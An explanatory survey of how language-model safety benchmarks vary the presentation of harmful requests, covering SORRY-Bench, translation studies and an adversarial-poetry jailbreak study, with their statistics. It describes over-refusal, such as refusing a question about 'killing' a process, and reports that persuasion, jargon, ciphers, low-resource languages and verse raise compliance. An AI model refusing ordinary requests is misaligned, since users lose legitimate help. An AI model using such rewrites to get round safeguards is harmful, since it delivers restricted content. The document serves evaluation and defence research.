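# Evaluating language model safety across genres and styles

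## What it means to vary presentation and hold content fixed

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and safety tests measure how often the models fail to refuse. Most tests give the model each request once, in direct prose. A smaller group of studies gives it the same request several times, as plain prose, as verse, in technical jargon or in an anxious tone, and measures whether its behaviour changes. These studies vary the presentation, which is how a request is expressed, and hold fixed the content, which is what it asks for. If a model refuses a request in prose but fulfils it in verse, it has a weakness that a prose test would miss, provided that the verse asks for the same thing.

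### Safety training and the direct request

In pretraining, a chat model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to decline certain categories of request, typically by rewarding the replies that people or other models prefer. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early analysis of why safety training fails, lists aiding crime, creating misinformation and leaking personal information as examples of what the training should prevent.

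A model can err by fulfilling a request it should have declined or by declining a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), a comparison of 24 models available in 2024, illustrates over-refusal with a question about how to "kill" a process, the ordinary computing term for stopping a running program. A model that refuses to answer is reacting to the word "kill" rather than to what the user is asking.

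The usual safety benchmark is a fixed list of harmful requests. The tester sends each one to the model, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels the reply safe or unsafe. One of the five sets in *HELM Safety* contains 100 requests, mostly no longer than two sentences and all plainly unsafe. The best models were already near the maximum score in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.981 out of 1 on the set that Kaiyom and colleagues considered the hardest of the five, and they took the high scores at the top as a sign that the tests were becoming less able to separate good models from better ones.

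Such a result may mean that the model recognised a harmful intention, or that it recognised a familiar sort of sentence. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that two widely used request sets rely heavily on overtly alarming words and contain many near-duplicates, so low compliance on them may partly reflect recognition of the wording. A benchmark that uses a single presentation cannot separate the two explanations, because the alarming wording and the harmful intention always appear together. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) warned that published test items can also end up in later models' training data, and that a model could then score highly while keeping serious weaknesses.

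### Genre, register, style and framing

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad treat the three terms in their title as perspectives on a text. Register concerns the situation of use. Conversation, for example, is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are addressing each other. Genre concerns the conventions that shape a complete text, such as how a letter opens and closes. A genre marker may occur only once in a text. Style, in their sense, covers choices that reflect the taste of an author or a period and serve no practical function.

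Safety researchers need slightly rougher definitions. A genre is a recognised kind of text with its own conventions, such as a poem, a memoir or an official memo. A register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as slang or bureaucratic prose. Framing is the purpose or situation the writer gives for a request, such as fiction, study or an appeal to authority.

Take a harmless question. Someone forgot this morning's tablet and wants to know whether to take it now or wait until tomorrow.

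- As a memo: "Subject: omitted dose. Please advise whether a patient who missed the morning tablet should take it on discovery or wait for the next scheduled dose."
- As a poem: "My morning tablet, still beside the cup, / and noon has come: am I to take it up, / or leave it lying for tomorrow's sun?"
- As a text message: "forgot my tablet this am, take it now or wait til tmrw?"

The memo and the poem differ in genre. The text message's clipped spelling is a feature of register. Adding "I am revising for a nursing exam" to any of them would change only the framing.

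Two of these rewrites also change the content slightly. The memo turns the forgetful person into a patient and the writer into a professional, who might reasonably get a more technical answer. The poem adds that it is noon, which a pharmacist would want to know. People who build systems for style transfer, the automatic rewriting of a text in another style, have often met this problem. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, observe that a rewrite must keep its content similar "for some definition of 'similar'", and that preserving meaning usually allows only minimal changes of style. Turning prose into verse is a large change. A study therefore has to check for intent preservation, the condition that the rewrite still asks for the same thing as the original, rather than assume it.

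The boundary between presentation and content is most disputed in fiction. Someone who requests a scene in which a character explains something may want the explanation or may just want the scene, and a writer who wants the scene will be content with dialogue that stays vague on technical points. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, allows characters in a narrative to say things that a model may not say to the user directly. For example, one bank robber may urge another on in a heist scene, though the model may not encourage a robbery. Under that rule the right answer depends on the presentation, so some replies to a fictional rewrite will be acceptable even though they would not be acceptable as replies to the original request.

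The same guidance forbids a model from enabling crime with information beyond common knowledge, even when the user shows no bad intent. This narrows the dispute, because working instructions are just as usable when a character recites them, while encouragement loses most of its force inside a story. A gap between prose and fiction is therefore easier to interpret when the requests are for instructions rather than opinions or encouragement.

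### The paired design

The basic experiment compares each request with itself.

1. The tester collects plain versions: harmful requests in direct prose.
2. A rewriter, either a person or a model, turns each plain version into another presentation, and someone checks that the intent has survived.
3. The tester sends both wordings to the target model, the one under test, with the same settings.
4. A judge labels every reply. The share of harmful requests that the target model has fulfilled, in the judge's view, is the compliance rate; papers also call it the attack success rate or fulfilment rate.
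5. The tester subtracts the compliance rate for the plain versions from the rate for their rewrites. The difference is the presentation gap.

A careful study adds benign counterparts, which are harmless requests in the same presentation. Without them, a model that refuses every request written in verse would look safe.

AILuminate is one ready source of plain versions. It holds 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, split evenly between a practice set and an official set. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to it. It has published 1,200 of the 12,000 practice prompts and supplies the rest on request. Ghosh and colleagues had their suppliers imitate two kinds of user, a "naive" one who asks straightforwardly and a "knowledgeable" one who adds a misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. Only the naive half of the prompts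 can serve as a plain baseline, because the knowledgeable half already carries a framing. The benchmark's predecessor, v0.5, is larger, with 43,090 items, but Vidgen and colleagues built those from templates, and requests from one template tend to succeed or fail together.

When a model does the rewriting, its output needs checking too, because a model's memo may not be much like the memos people write. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared texts from seven open models with human texts in five registers, from conversation to news reports, and found that the models differed from human usage in every setup.

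Suppose a tester sends a target model 100 requests, each once in prose and once in verse. The judge finds 4 unsafe replies in prose and 40 in verse, and 3 of the requests get an unsafe reply in both forms.

| | Verse: unsafe | Verse: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose: unsafe | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Prose: safe | 37 | 59 | 96 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The presentation gap is 40% minus 4%, or 36 percentage points. The inner cells show that verse changed the outcome from safe to unsafe for 37 requests and from unsafe to safe for 1, a net change of 36 out of 100.

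McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, can be used to check whether chance could explain this result. It uses only the 38 requests whose label changed. If verse made no difference and replies merely varied from run to run, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a fair coin toss. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 37 to 1 would then be about 3 in ten billion. The test leaves out the other 62 requests, whose labels were the same both times, because pairs that agree "carry no information about a difference", as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) puts it in explaining the same test.

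The usual statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of changes in one direction and c is the number in the other. For the verse example, this is 36² / 38, or about 34, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. *FutureBench* (2026) applies an exact version of the test to 902 items under different prompts, to see whether the prompt changes how often a model adopts a false answer, rather than how often it complies.

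The test can show that a difference exists, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is. A split of 37 to 1 among 10,000 requests would give the same statistic, even though the gap would be only 0.36 percentage points. A study should therefore report the gap with its margin of error, which in the verse example runs from roughly 26 to 46 points. The test is also less able to detect a difference when a model refuses nearly everything in both presentations, because few labels change. If five labels change, all from safe to unsafe, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too conservative and favour a modified "mid-p" version, which gives 0.031 for the same five changes.

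Pairing can considerably reduce the amount of testing needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons between models that had answered the same questions, and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the formula for unpaired samples. The reduction depends on how strongly the two outcomes are correlated. In the verse example the correlation is weak, and pairing would cut the number of requests by only about a tenth. The better reason to pair is that both presentations then cover the same requests, so a more harmful mix of topics on one side cannot cause the gap between them.

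McNemar's test assumes that the requests are independent of one another, so twenty near-copies of one request provide little more evidence than one. Allowing for this dependence can change the results considerably. When Kotawala accounted for clustering by subject in a test of general knowledge, the number of adjacent pairs in the top ten that the data could not firmly separate rose from 4 of 9 to 6 of 9.

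### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. These models are long superseded, but later papers still use the study's terms. Given 32 harmful requests in plain form as a control, GPT-4 gave one unsafe reply and Claude v1.3 gave none. But for each request, at least one of 28 altered versions drew an unsafe reply from each model. Because this result counts the most successful of 28 versions, we can infer little from it about the average effect of any single change. It does show that a model's refusal of the plain version did not reliably predict that it would refuse the same request in other forms. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes for these failures.

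The first is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and answer kinds of requests that it never learned to refuse. For genre, this predicts the widest gaps where the model understands the genre well but rarely saw it in safety training. The gap should shrink once developers add harmful requests in that genre to safety training. It should also be small in a model too weak to follow the rewrite, so it may grow with capability. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could follow some disguised inputs that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, and that it did so with fewer safeguards.

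Competing objectives, the other cause, would operate even in a genre the model knows well. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly and following instructions as well as for being safe, and a request can set these aims against each other. On this account, a genre matters because of the task that comes with it. A rewrite that asks the model to stay in character or finish a poem gives it a reason to carry on, whereas putting the same bare question in slang or officialese should make little difference. Extra training on refusals in verse should also help less, because the aims would still conflict. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not by itself solve either problem.

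One of their observations fits the first account well. Claude v1.3, which had apparently learned to refuse harmful role play, resisted every role-play attack they tried but gave way to other kinds of attack. It also over-refused, rejecting a harmless request in the same role-play settings. Training seems to have taught it to avoid a particular presentation, but not to recognise the intention behind the request in other forms.

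Neither account is settled. Wei and colleagues could test the commercial models only from outside and described their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair "a prominent hypothesis", and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) leans towards mismatched generalisation, arguing that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its data. The two can also act together, since a poem may be rare in safety training and also prompt the model to play along.

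A presentation gap may also have little to do with either. The rewriter may have changed the request, or the new version may be longer or set a different task. The judge may misread replies in an unusual form. The tester may have kept only the rewrites that worked, or the replies may vary from run to run.

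## SORRY-Bench: the same requests in 20 linguistic forms

Safety researchers have often compared models across topics without controlling the form of the requests. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *SORRY-Bench* that every request in AdvBench, a widely used set, is an imperative. Their benchmark was an early attempt to vary topic and form together. It contains 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics, and each request also appears in 20 other forms, from slang to Morse code. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. But researchers still use the design, and it exposed a problem that affects many later studies, which is that a nonsensical answer is neither compliance nor refusal.

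### Ten requests for each of 44 topics

Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort 3,656 requests from ten earlier data sets by topic. Four of the researchers read the requests that fitted no topic and revised the list of topics until they agreed that it was complete. Of the 44 topics, 5 concern hate speech and 19 concern crimes or civil wrongs. Another 15 are potentially inappropriate subjects, such as fake news and political campaigning. The last 5 cover medical, legal and other advice that a model may not be qualified to give.

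In the older datasets, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes each appeared nearly three times as often as self-harm. To balance the topics, nine collectors assembled exactly ten requests for each and wrote many of them from scratch. Only 26 of the 440 requests are identical to ones in the older datasets.

Pairing stops an uneven mix of topics from creating a presentation gap, but the mix can still change the gap's size because a form may affect some topics more than others. If slang raised compliance by 30 points for fraud and had no effect for self-harm, a set with three fraud requests for every self-harm request would show a 22.5-point gap, while a balanced set would show a 15-point gap.

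Compliance also has more room to rise on some topics than on others. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on the plain versions of the requests. Average compliance was 9 to 11% for harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children, and 74 to 80% for legal advice, promoting a religion and promoting an ethical belief. A rewrite can therefore raise average compliance by at most about 90 percentage points on the first group of topics and 20 to 26 on the second.

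A drawback of equal weighting is that legal advice counts as much as terrorism. Many developers allow their models to discuss the law, so part of every compliance rate reflects developers' policies rather than safety failures. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain requests and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo with 16%. Xie and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rate to OpenAI's more permissive guidelines. According to the notes to a later release of the data, *sorry bench 202503* (2025), users may drop any topics they consider permissible.

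### What the 20 forms change

All 440 plain versions are imperatives, so every rewrite starts from the same grammatical form. Rewriting them in 20 forms produced 8,800 further requests.

| Family | Forms | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing styles | Question, slang, uncommon dialect, technical terms, misspellings, role play | The wording; role play also adds an imagined situation |
| Persuasion | Logical appeal, evidence-based persuasion, expert endorsement, authority endorsement, misrepresentation | The request gains an argument, a backer or a claimed purpose |
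| Encodings | ASCII codes, Caesar cipher, Atbash cipher, Morse code | The model has to decode the text before it can answer |
| Languages | French, Simplified Chinese, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil | The whole language |

Only five of these are meant to change the wording and nothing else: questions, slang, dialect, technical terms and misspellings. Even rephrasing a request as a question can change its content. "Write a letter of complaint" calls for a letter, whereas "How do I write a letter of complaint?" can be answered with advice.

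Role play and persuasion reframe the request, and persuasion also adds claims that the plain version did not make. Encodings and translations test both whether a model can read the request and whether it will refuse. None of the 20 forms is a genre, such as a poem or a memo, and none varies emotional tone.

GPT-4 rewrote the requests in the different writing styles and persuasion techniques, working from a few examples, and Google Translate translated them into the other languages. In describing this process, Xie and colleagues mention no separate check that the rewrites kept the original intent. Because every model received the same rewrites, any flaw in the rewrites for one form would affect all the results for that form.

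### Results for eight models

SORRY-Bench tested only eight models on the full set of forms because of the computation required. The table gives compliance on the plain requests and how much it changed, in percentage points, under seven of the forms.

| Model | Plain | Question | Slang | Technical terms | Logical appeal | Caesar | Atbash | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 | +12 | +19 | +60 | +16 | −30 | +1 |
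| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | −1 | +3 | +15 | +52 | −14 | −16 | +22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +2 | +5 | +10 | +38 | −21 | −22 | +33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | −1 | +9 | +10 | +43 | −33 | −35 | +34 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −1 | −4 | +17 | +67 | −18 | −18 | +56 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −8 | −4 | +13 | +38 | −32 | −34 | −22 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −13 | −11 | +16 | +13 | −67 | −67 | −49 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | −11 | 0 | +8 | +11 | −67 | −68 | −41 |

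Technical terms had the most consistent effect of any writing style, raising compliance by 8 to 19 points in all eight models. This is some evidence for mismatched generalisation, one of the two explanations from 2023, because rewriting a request in jargon adds neither a new task nor a reason to comply. Jargon may also replace the alarming words that Golchin and Wetter found to be common in the standard request sets. However, the eight results are not independent, since they all depend on the same GPT-4 rewrites.

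Phrasing requests as questions lowered compliance in six of the eight models, but in three of those the drop was only one point, or four or five requests out of 440. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran one model twice on the plain versions with identical settings and got 14.2% and 14.7%, so a one-point change is hard to tell from run-to-run variation. The drops of 8 to 13 points for Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat are more convincing, though they may partly reflect that the questions ask for information rather than a finished text.

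Slang raised compliance by 12 points in GPT-4o and lowered it by 11 in Mistral. The average change across the eight models was about one point, far from the change in either model. The effect of dialect also varied, from a rise of 14 points in GPT-4o to a fall of 4 in Gemma.

For six of the eight models, a persuasion technique produced the largest rise in compliance of all 20 forms, although for Llama 3 8B it tied with translation into Malayalam. For the other two, Mistral and OpenChat, role play raised compliance most, by 30 and 28 points. Both already complied with about two-thirds of the plain requests, so no form could have added much more than 30 points.

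The size of the persuasion effect fits the other explanation from 2023, competing objectives, because an argument or an endorsement adds a reason to comply that competes with refusing. But it is a poor estimate of the effect of style alone, because a persuasive rewrite also adds new claims, and the model may be responding to those claims rather than to the style.

### Seven thousand labels by hand

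To test how well automated judges work, six of the researchers labelled 7,040 replies. For each of the 440 requests, they read eight replies to the plain version and eight to rewritten versions. They counted a reply as compliance if it contained substantial content that directly served the request, even if it opened with a refusal or a warning. They counted everything else, including nonsense, as refusal. They labelled 30.4% of the replies as compliant.

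All six also labelled the same 100 replies. Their average agreement was 0.905 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Annotators took much longer to label replies to rewritten requests. Each spent about two hours on replies to the plain versions, or roughly 12 seconds per label, and five hours on an equal number of replies to rewrites, or roughly 31 seconds per label. Some models just repeated a translated request back. Encoded requests often drew meaningless text, and persuasive requests sometimes drew a bulleted list that looked helpful but did not provide what the user wanted.

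The annotators and the automated judge compared every reply with the plain version of the request, even when the model had seen a rewrite. This gives some protection against poor rewriting. If GPT-4 toned a request down and the model answered only the milder question, the reply should not count as compliance with the original. The rule cannot correct for cases where the softened wording makes a model less likely to refuse and it then supplies the harmful material.

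Xie and colleagues trained a small judge on 2,640 of the human labels and tested it on the other 4,400, where its kappa with those labels was 0.81. The judge's known mistakes include taking bulleted lists for compliance and disclaimers for refusal, so a judge may respond to a reply's style as well as its content.

### Refusal or failure to understand

Counting nonsense as refusal affects the results for the encodings most. For seven of the eight models, compliance fell to 5% or less under all four encodings. Mistral 7B, one of the least cautious models in the study, went from 67% on plain requests to about zero in ASCII codes, which replace each character with a number. Xie and colleagues attribute the low rates to most of the models being unable to understand or carry out the encoded requests, so low compliance here does not necessarily mean a model is safer.

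GPT-4o's results support them. Its compliance rose from 30% in plain English to 42% in ASCII codes and 46% in the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It fell to 10% in Morse code and to zero in Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. One explanation is that GPT-4o could read ASCII codes and the Caesar cipher well but Morse code and Atbash badly or not at all, and that it refused less often than in plain English when it could read the request. Two alternatives seem less likely. If encoded text in general made GPT-4o more cautious, all four rates should have fallen, and there is no obvious reason why safety training would cover Atbash but miss the Caesar cipher.

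The rises do not isolate the effect of encoding, because the encoded requests came with instructions and worked examples that the plain versions lacked. The scoring is also uncertain, because the testers decode every reply before judging it, assuming the model answered in the same code. Latif and colleagues note that decoding turns a reply in ordinary English into noise, which the judge marks as non-compliant. A model could therefore fulfil a request in plain English and still receive a safe label.

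A little arithmetic shows how much depends on comprehension. If a model can comply only with requests it understands, then

compliance rate = share understood × compliance rate among those understood.

GPT-4o complied with 10% of the requests in Morse code, compared with 30% in plain English. The 10% rate doesn't show how many of the Morse code requests the model understood. If it understood nearly all of them, its compliance fell by about 20 points. If it understood only a quarter, it complied with 40% of the ones it could read, which is higher than the rate for plain English.

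A tester can use harmless requests in the same form to distinguish refusal from inability to answer. The tester encodes harmless requests of similar length and difficulty, adds the same instructions and counts how many the model answers usefully. A model that answers most of the harmless requests but few of the harmful ones is probably refusing. If it fails on both, its low compliance is weak evidence about its safety. The labels need at least three categories (refused, complied and unclear), because a model may also reject harmless requests for being in code.

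Dahir (2026) ran such a check for translation in *SomaliBench Eval*. Dahir gave four open models each 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and a judge sorted the replies into those three categories. Dahir then gave the same models 50 harmless requests in Somali.

| Model | Complied: English | Complied: Somali | Refused: English | Refused: Somali | Unclear: Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali requests |
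|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 17% | 4% | 83% | 5% | 91% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 12% | 100% | 7% | 81% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4% | 4% | 96% | 25% | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 10% | 100% | 60% | 30% | 32% |

Aya's results in Somali depend on how unclear replies are scored. Its refusal rate fell by 78 points, so it appears much less safe. Under SORRY-Bench's rule, which counts unclear replies as refusals, its compliance rate would fall from 17% to 4%, making it seem safer. Neither reading is sound, because Aya answered only 2% of the harmless Somali requests helpfully and refused 34%.

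Gemma was the only one of the four models that could do much in Somali, so its result is the most informative about safety. It complied with 10 harmful requests in Somali and none in English, and nine of those replies were coherent. This is a real weakness, but much smaller than the 40-point drop in its refusals suggests.

### Low-resource languages and the LSR benchmark

When SORRY-Bench's requests were translated into Malayalam, Marathi and Tamil, which have relatively little training text, compliance fell by 20 to 58 points in Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat. It rose by 20 to 60 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemma and the two Llama models, and hardly changed in GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues link the falls to poor command of the languages and note that the models whose compliance rose were better at conversing in them. Models may therefore learn to read a language before they learn to refuse in it,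 and GPT-4o seems to have learned to do both. If so, a somewhat more capable model would look less safe than a weaker one.

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, but fewer in four West African languages: 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The refusal rates roughly follow how much text exists online in each language, and Faruna concludes that safety training in English does not carry over to these languages.

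The design cannot establish Faruna's claim that language is the dominant factor. There were only 14 requests per language, so each one changes a language's result by about seven points. The English requests were direct, while those in the other languages had a cultural framing, such as a historical story or an appeal to a traditional authority, so language and framing changed together. In SORRY-Bench, an authority's endorsement alone raised compliance by 20 to 61 points on English requests. Separating the effects of language and framing would require testing the framed requests in English as well.

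The scoring classifier checked for English refusal phrases and treated replies under 20 words as likely refusals. It counted all other replies as compliant, so a long refusal in Yoruba or a long nonsensical reply would appear as a safety failure. Under SORRY-Bench's rule, by contrast, nonsense makes a model look safer.

Faruna had the requests written directly in each language, partly to rule out weak comprehension as an explanation, but a model that reads Igala poorly can still misunderstand a well-written request. Poor comprehension and poor safety training would both be worst in the languages with the least text, so the ranking of the languages cannot show which one caused the failures. Faruna documents one harmful reply in each of the four languages to a request that the model refused in English, which shows that some of the failures are real.

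Faruna defines "refusal centroid drift" as 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate in a language to the rate in English, but the four published figures are simple differences between the two rates. For Igala, the definition gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the published figure is 0.55, the difference between 90% and 35%.

### Saturation and a rerun in 2026

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, a collection of item-by-item results from 270 benchmarks, lists SORRY-Bench as saturated. A benchmark is usually called saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as top scores that are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level any model has reached.

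Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* entry covers less than 3% of the possible combinations of model, request and condition, with 7,200 human-labelled replies from 31 models to 450 requests under 19 conditions. The 450 requests match the first version of *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which had 9,000 rewrites rather than 8,800. Eight models received the same label on every reply in the sample, so the lab's statistical model cannot place them on its scale.

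The November 2026 rerun by Latif and colleagues is better evidence about recent models. They tested 17 model configurations on all 20 forms and scored the replies with the benchmark's own judge. The table gives average compliance for each family of forms.

| Model | Plain | Writing styles | Persuasion | Encodings | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 17.0% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
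| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 45.1% | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 47.9% | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% | 82.8% | 1.4% | 18.3% |

On the plain requests, the three commercial models score close together, and Qwen, a very small open model, appears safer than any of them. Persuasive rewrites reverse that order and separate GPT-5.5 from the two Claude models by about 30 points, so some rewrites are still useful for comparing the leading models even if the plain requests no longer are.

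These rates call for the same caution as the older ones. Under a different judge, which looked for unsafe assistance, the three commercial models scored only 3.4 to 5.5% on the plain versions. In that audit, GPT-5.5 returned nothing or its provider blocked the exchange for 91 of the 440 plain requests, and Latif and colleagues counted all 91 as safe. The rewrites may also have entered the models' training data.

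The rerun suggests that changing only the wording has a small average effect on the commercial models. On average, the six writing styles raised compliance by about 2 points in GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and by less than 1 point in Claude Opus 4.8. However, slang alone raised GPT-5.5's rate by 9 points, more than any other form did.

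## Harmful requests rewritten as poems

SORRY-Bench's 20 forms did not include any genres. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues at Icaro Lab, a group at DEXAI and Sapienza University of Rome, tested poetry on 25 models from nine providers in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025). In their summary, hand-written poems drew unsafe replies 62% of the time and automatic rewrites about 43%, up to 18 times the rate for prose. The two percentages come from separate experiments, and only the one with automatic rewrites allows a comparison between verse and prose.

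### Twenty poems without prose versions

The first experiment used 20 poems in English and Italian about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. The researchers wrote these poems themselves, according to *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), a report by the German broadcaster DW. Each model answered each poem once, and 310 of the 500 replies were unsafe. Compliance ranged from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only 20 poems per model, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

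Bisconti and colleagues report no results for the same 20 requests in prose, so readers can't calculate the presentation gap for this experiment.

A later study from the same laboratory suggests that the rate of unsafe replies to prose may not have been low. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested one open model, Qwen3-14B, on 20 poems and their prose versions, covering the same four kinds of risk, and labelled the replies by hand. Seven replies to the poems and six to the prose were unsafe. The researchers do not say whether these are the poems from 2025, and 20 pairs are too few to rule out a sizeable gap between poems and prose.

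The results table describes the curated prompts as the "Top 20", but Bisconti and colleagues do not say how many poems they drafted or how they picked these. If they tested drafts on models and kept the successful ones, the reported average would be too high, even if every draft was equally effective. Suppose someone writes 100 poems, each with a 40% chance of drawing an unsafe reply, tries each one five times and keeps the 20 with the most successes. Those 20 will average about 70% in the trial through luck, and about 40% if someone runs them again.

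If some poems really are more effective than others, poems selected for their success will keep part of their advantage when retested, but their average success rate will describe the best poems rather than poems in general. Revising a poem until it gets past a model creates much the same bias as discarding the drafts that failed. A hand-picked set is useful to developers because it can show that effective poems exist, but it cannot be used to estimate the average effect of verse.

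Co-author Federico Pierucci told DW that the hand-written poems worked best and that people are apparently still better poets than machines. The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the hand-written and machine-written poems also differ in their requests, their languages and how the researchers selected them.

### The same 1,200 requests in prose and verse

For the second experiment, Bisconti and colleagues took 1,200 requests from AILuminate, 100 in each hazard category. DeepSeek-R1 turned each request into verse in a single attempt, using five of the hand-written poems as style examples. Each model then received both versions of every request once, which produced about 60,000 replies.

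Average compliance rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse, a presentation gap of 35 percentage points. Compliance rose in every hazard category, by between 25 points (sexual content) and 45 points (privacy). The increase varied much more between providers. The last column of the table shows each provider's average result on the 20 hand-written poems.

| Provider | Prose | Automatic verse | Gap (points) | Hand-written poems |
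|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | +62.1 | 92% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | +56.9 | 88% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | +55.9 | 80% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | +48.8 | 87% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.0% | 52.2% | +46.2 | 75% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | +38.2 | 70% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | +23.1 | 40% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | +6.9 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | +3.1 | 30% |

Prose scores would not have predicted this spread. Qwen's and Moonshot's models complied with about 6% of the prose requests, a lower rate than xAI's models, but they complied with far more of the poems than xAI's did. Anthropic's models complied with 5% of the automatic poems and 30% of the hand-written ones. Without prose versions of the hand-written poems, we can't tell whether those poems were more effective or the models would have answered those requests anyway.

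The figure of 18 times comes from one model, Qwen3-Max, whose compliance rate rose from 2.9% for prose to 55.4% for poems. The next-highest ratio is about 11, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but its rate rose by only 8 points, from 0.8% to 8.9%. Ratios become very large when the prose rate is close to zero, so the difference in percentage points better measures how much behaviour changed.

Verse did not increase unsafe replies in every model, although the paper's title calls the effect universal. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe replies to 2.3% of requests in prose (about 27) and 0.6% in verse (about 7). Bisconti and colleagues do not report how many requests drew unsafe replies in both forms, but McNemar's statistic for this drop would be at least 12 whatever the overlap, above the 3.84 needed for significance. GPT-5 nano rose from about 10 requests to about 18. Its statistic could be anywhere between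 2.3 and 8, so the published totals are not enough to tell whether verse had any effect on that model.

### What the rewriting changed

Half of the 1,200 requests are AILuminate's "knowledgeable" ones, whose prose versions already include a framing. Bisconti and colleagues do not report results for the two halves separately. If the framing made the prose more effective, the gap between the poems and prose without it would be larger than 35 points.

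To check that each poem preserved the intent of the original request, they tested whether it stayed in the same hazard category, and they discarded fewer than 1% for failing. This is a weak test, because a request for a bread recipe could become a request to describe a loaf and still count as cookery. They acknowledge some "minor semantic drift" but do not measure it.

Bisconti and colleagues describe the change as purely stylistic and say they barred the rewriter from making requests more harmful. Sorokoletova and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 to turn AILuminate requests into poems, 1,200 in all, and the instruction they print required more than a change of form. If the 2025 poems came from the same instruction, the 35-point gap includes the effect of those other changes. The five style examples came from the hand-picked set, so the automatic poems may have inherited features the researchers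 already knew were effective.

### Small models and large ones

The results of Bisconti and colleagues do not show a general trend with model size, although their paper argues that smaller models resist poetry better. In OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the smaller models did comply less often with the automatic poems, at 1.5% for nano, 3.7% for mini and 6.1% for the full model. OpenAI's two open models show the reverse, with 23% for the 20-billion-parameter version and 9% for the 120-billion one. Qwen's smaller model also did worse than its larger one, and the three Gemini models were within two points of one another.

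Where small models score better, they may have missed the request, a possibility that Bisconti and colleagues raise. One of their examples of a safe reply is a general comment on what a poem describes, but a model might also write that if it mistook a harmful request for a literary exercise. Benign counterparts would help here, as with SORRY-Bench's encodings, but the study included none. Claude Haiku 4.5's very low rate could therefore reflect good judgement or a habit of refusing poems.

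### Three judges that were also test subjects

Three open models judged every reply: gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. When they disagreed, a person inspected the reply. All three judges were also among the models being tested, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the poems. DeepSeek-R1 showed no obvious sign of being especially vulnerable to its own poems, since it complied with 68% of them, compared with 72% and 77% for the other two DeepSeek models. It is unknown whether the judges were more lenient towards their own replies.

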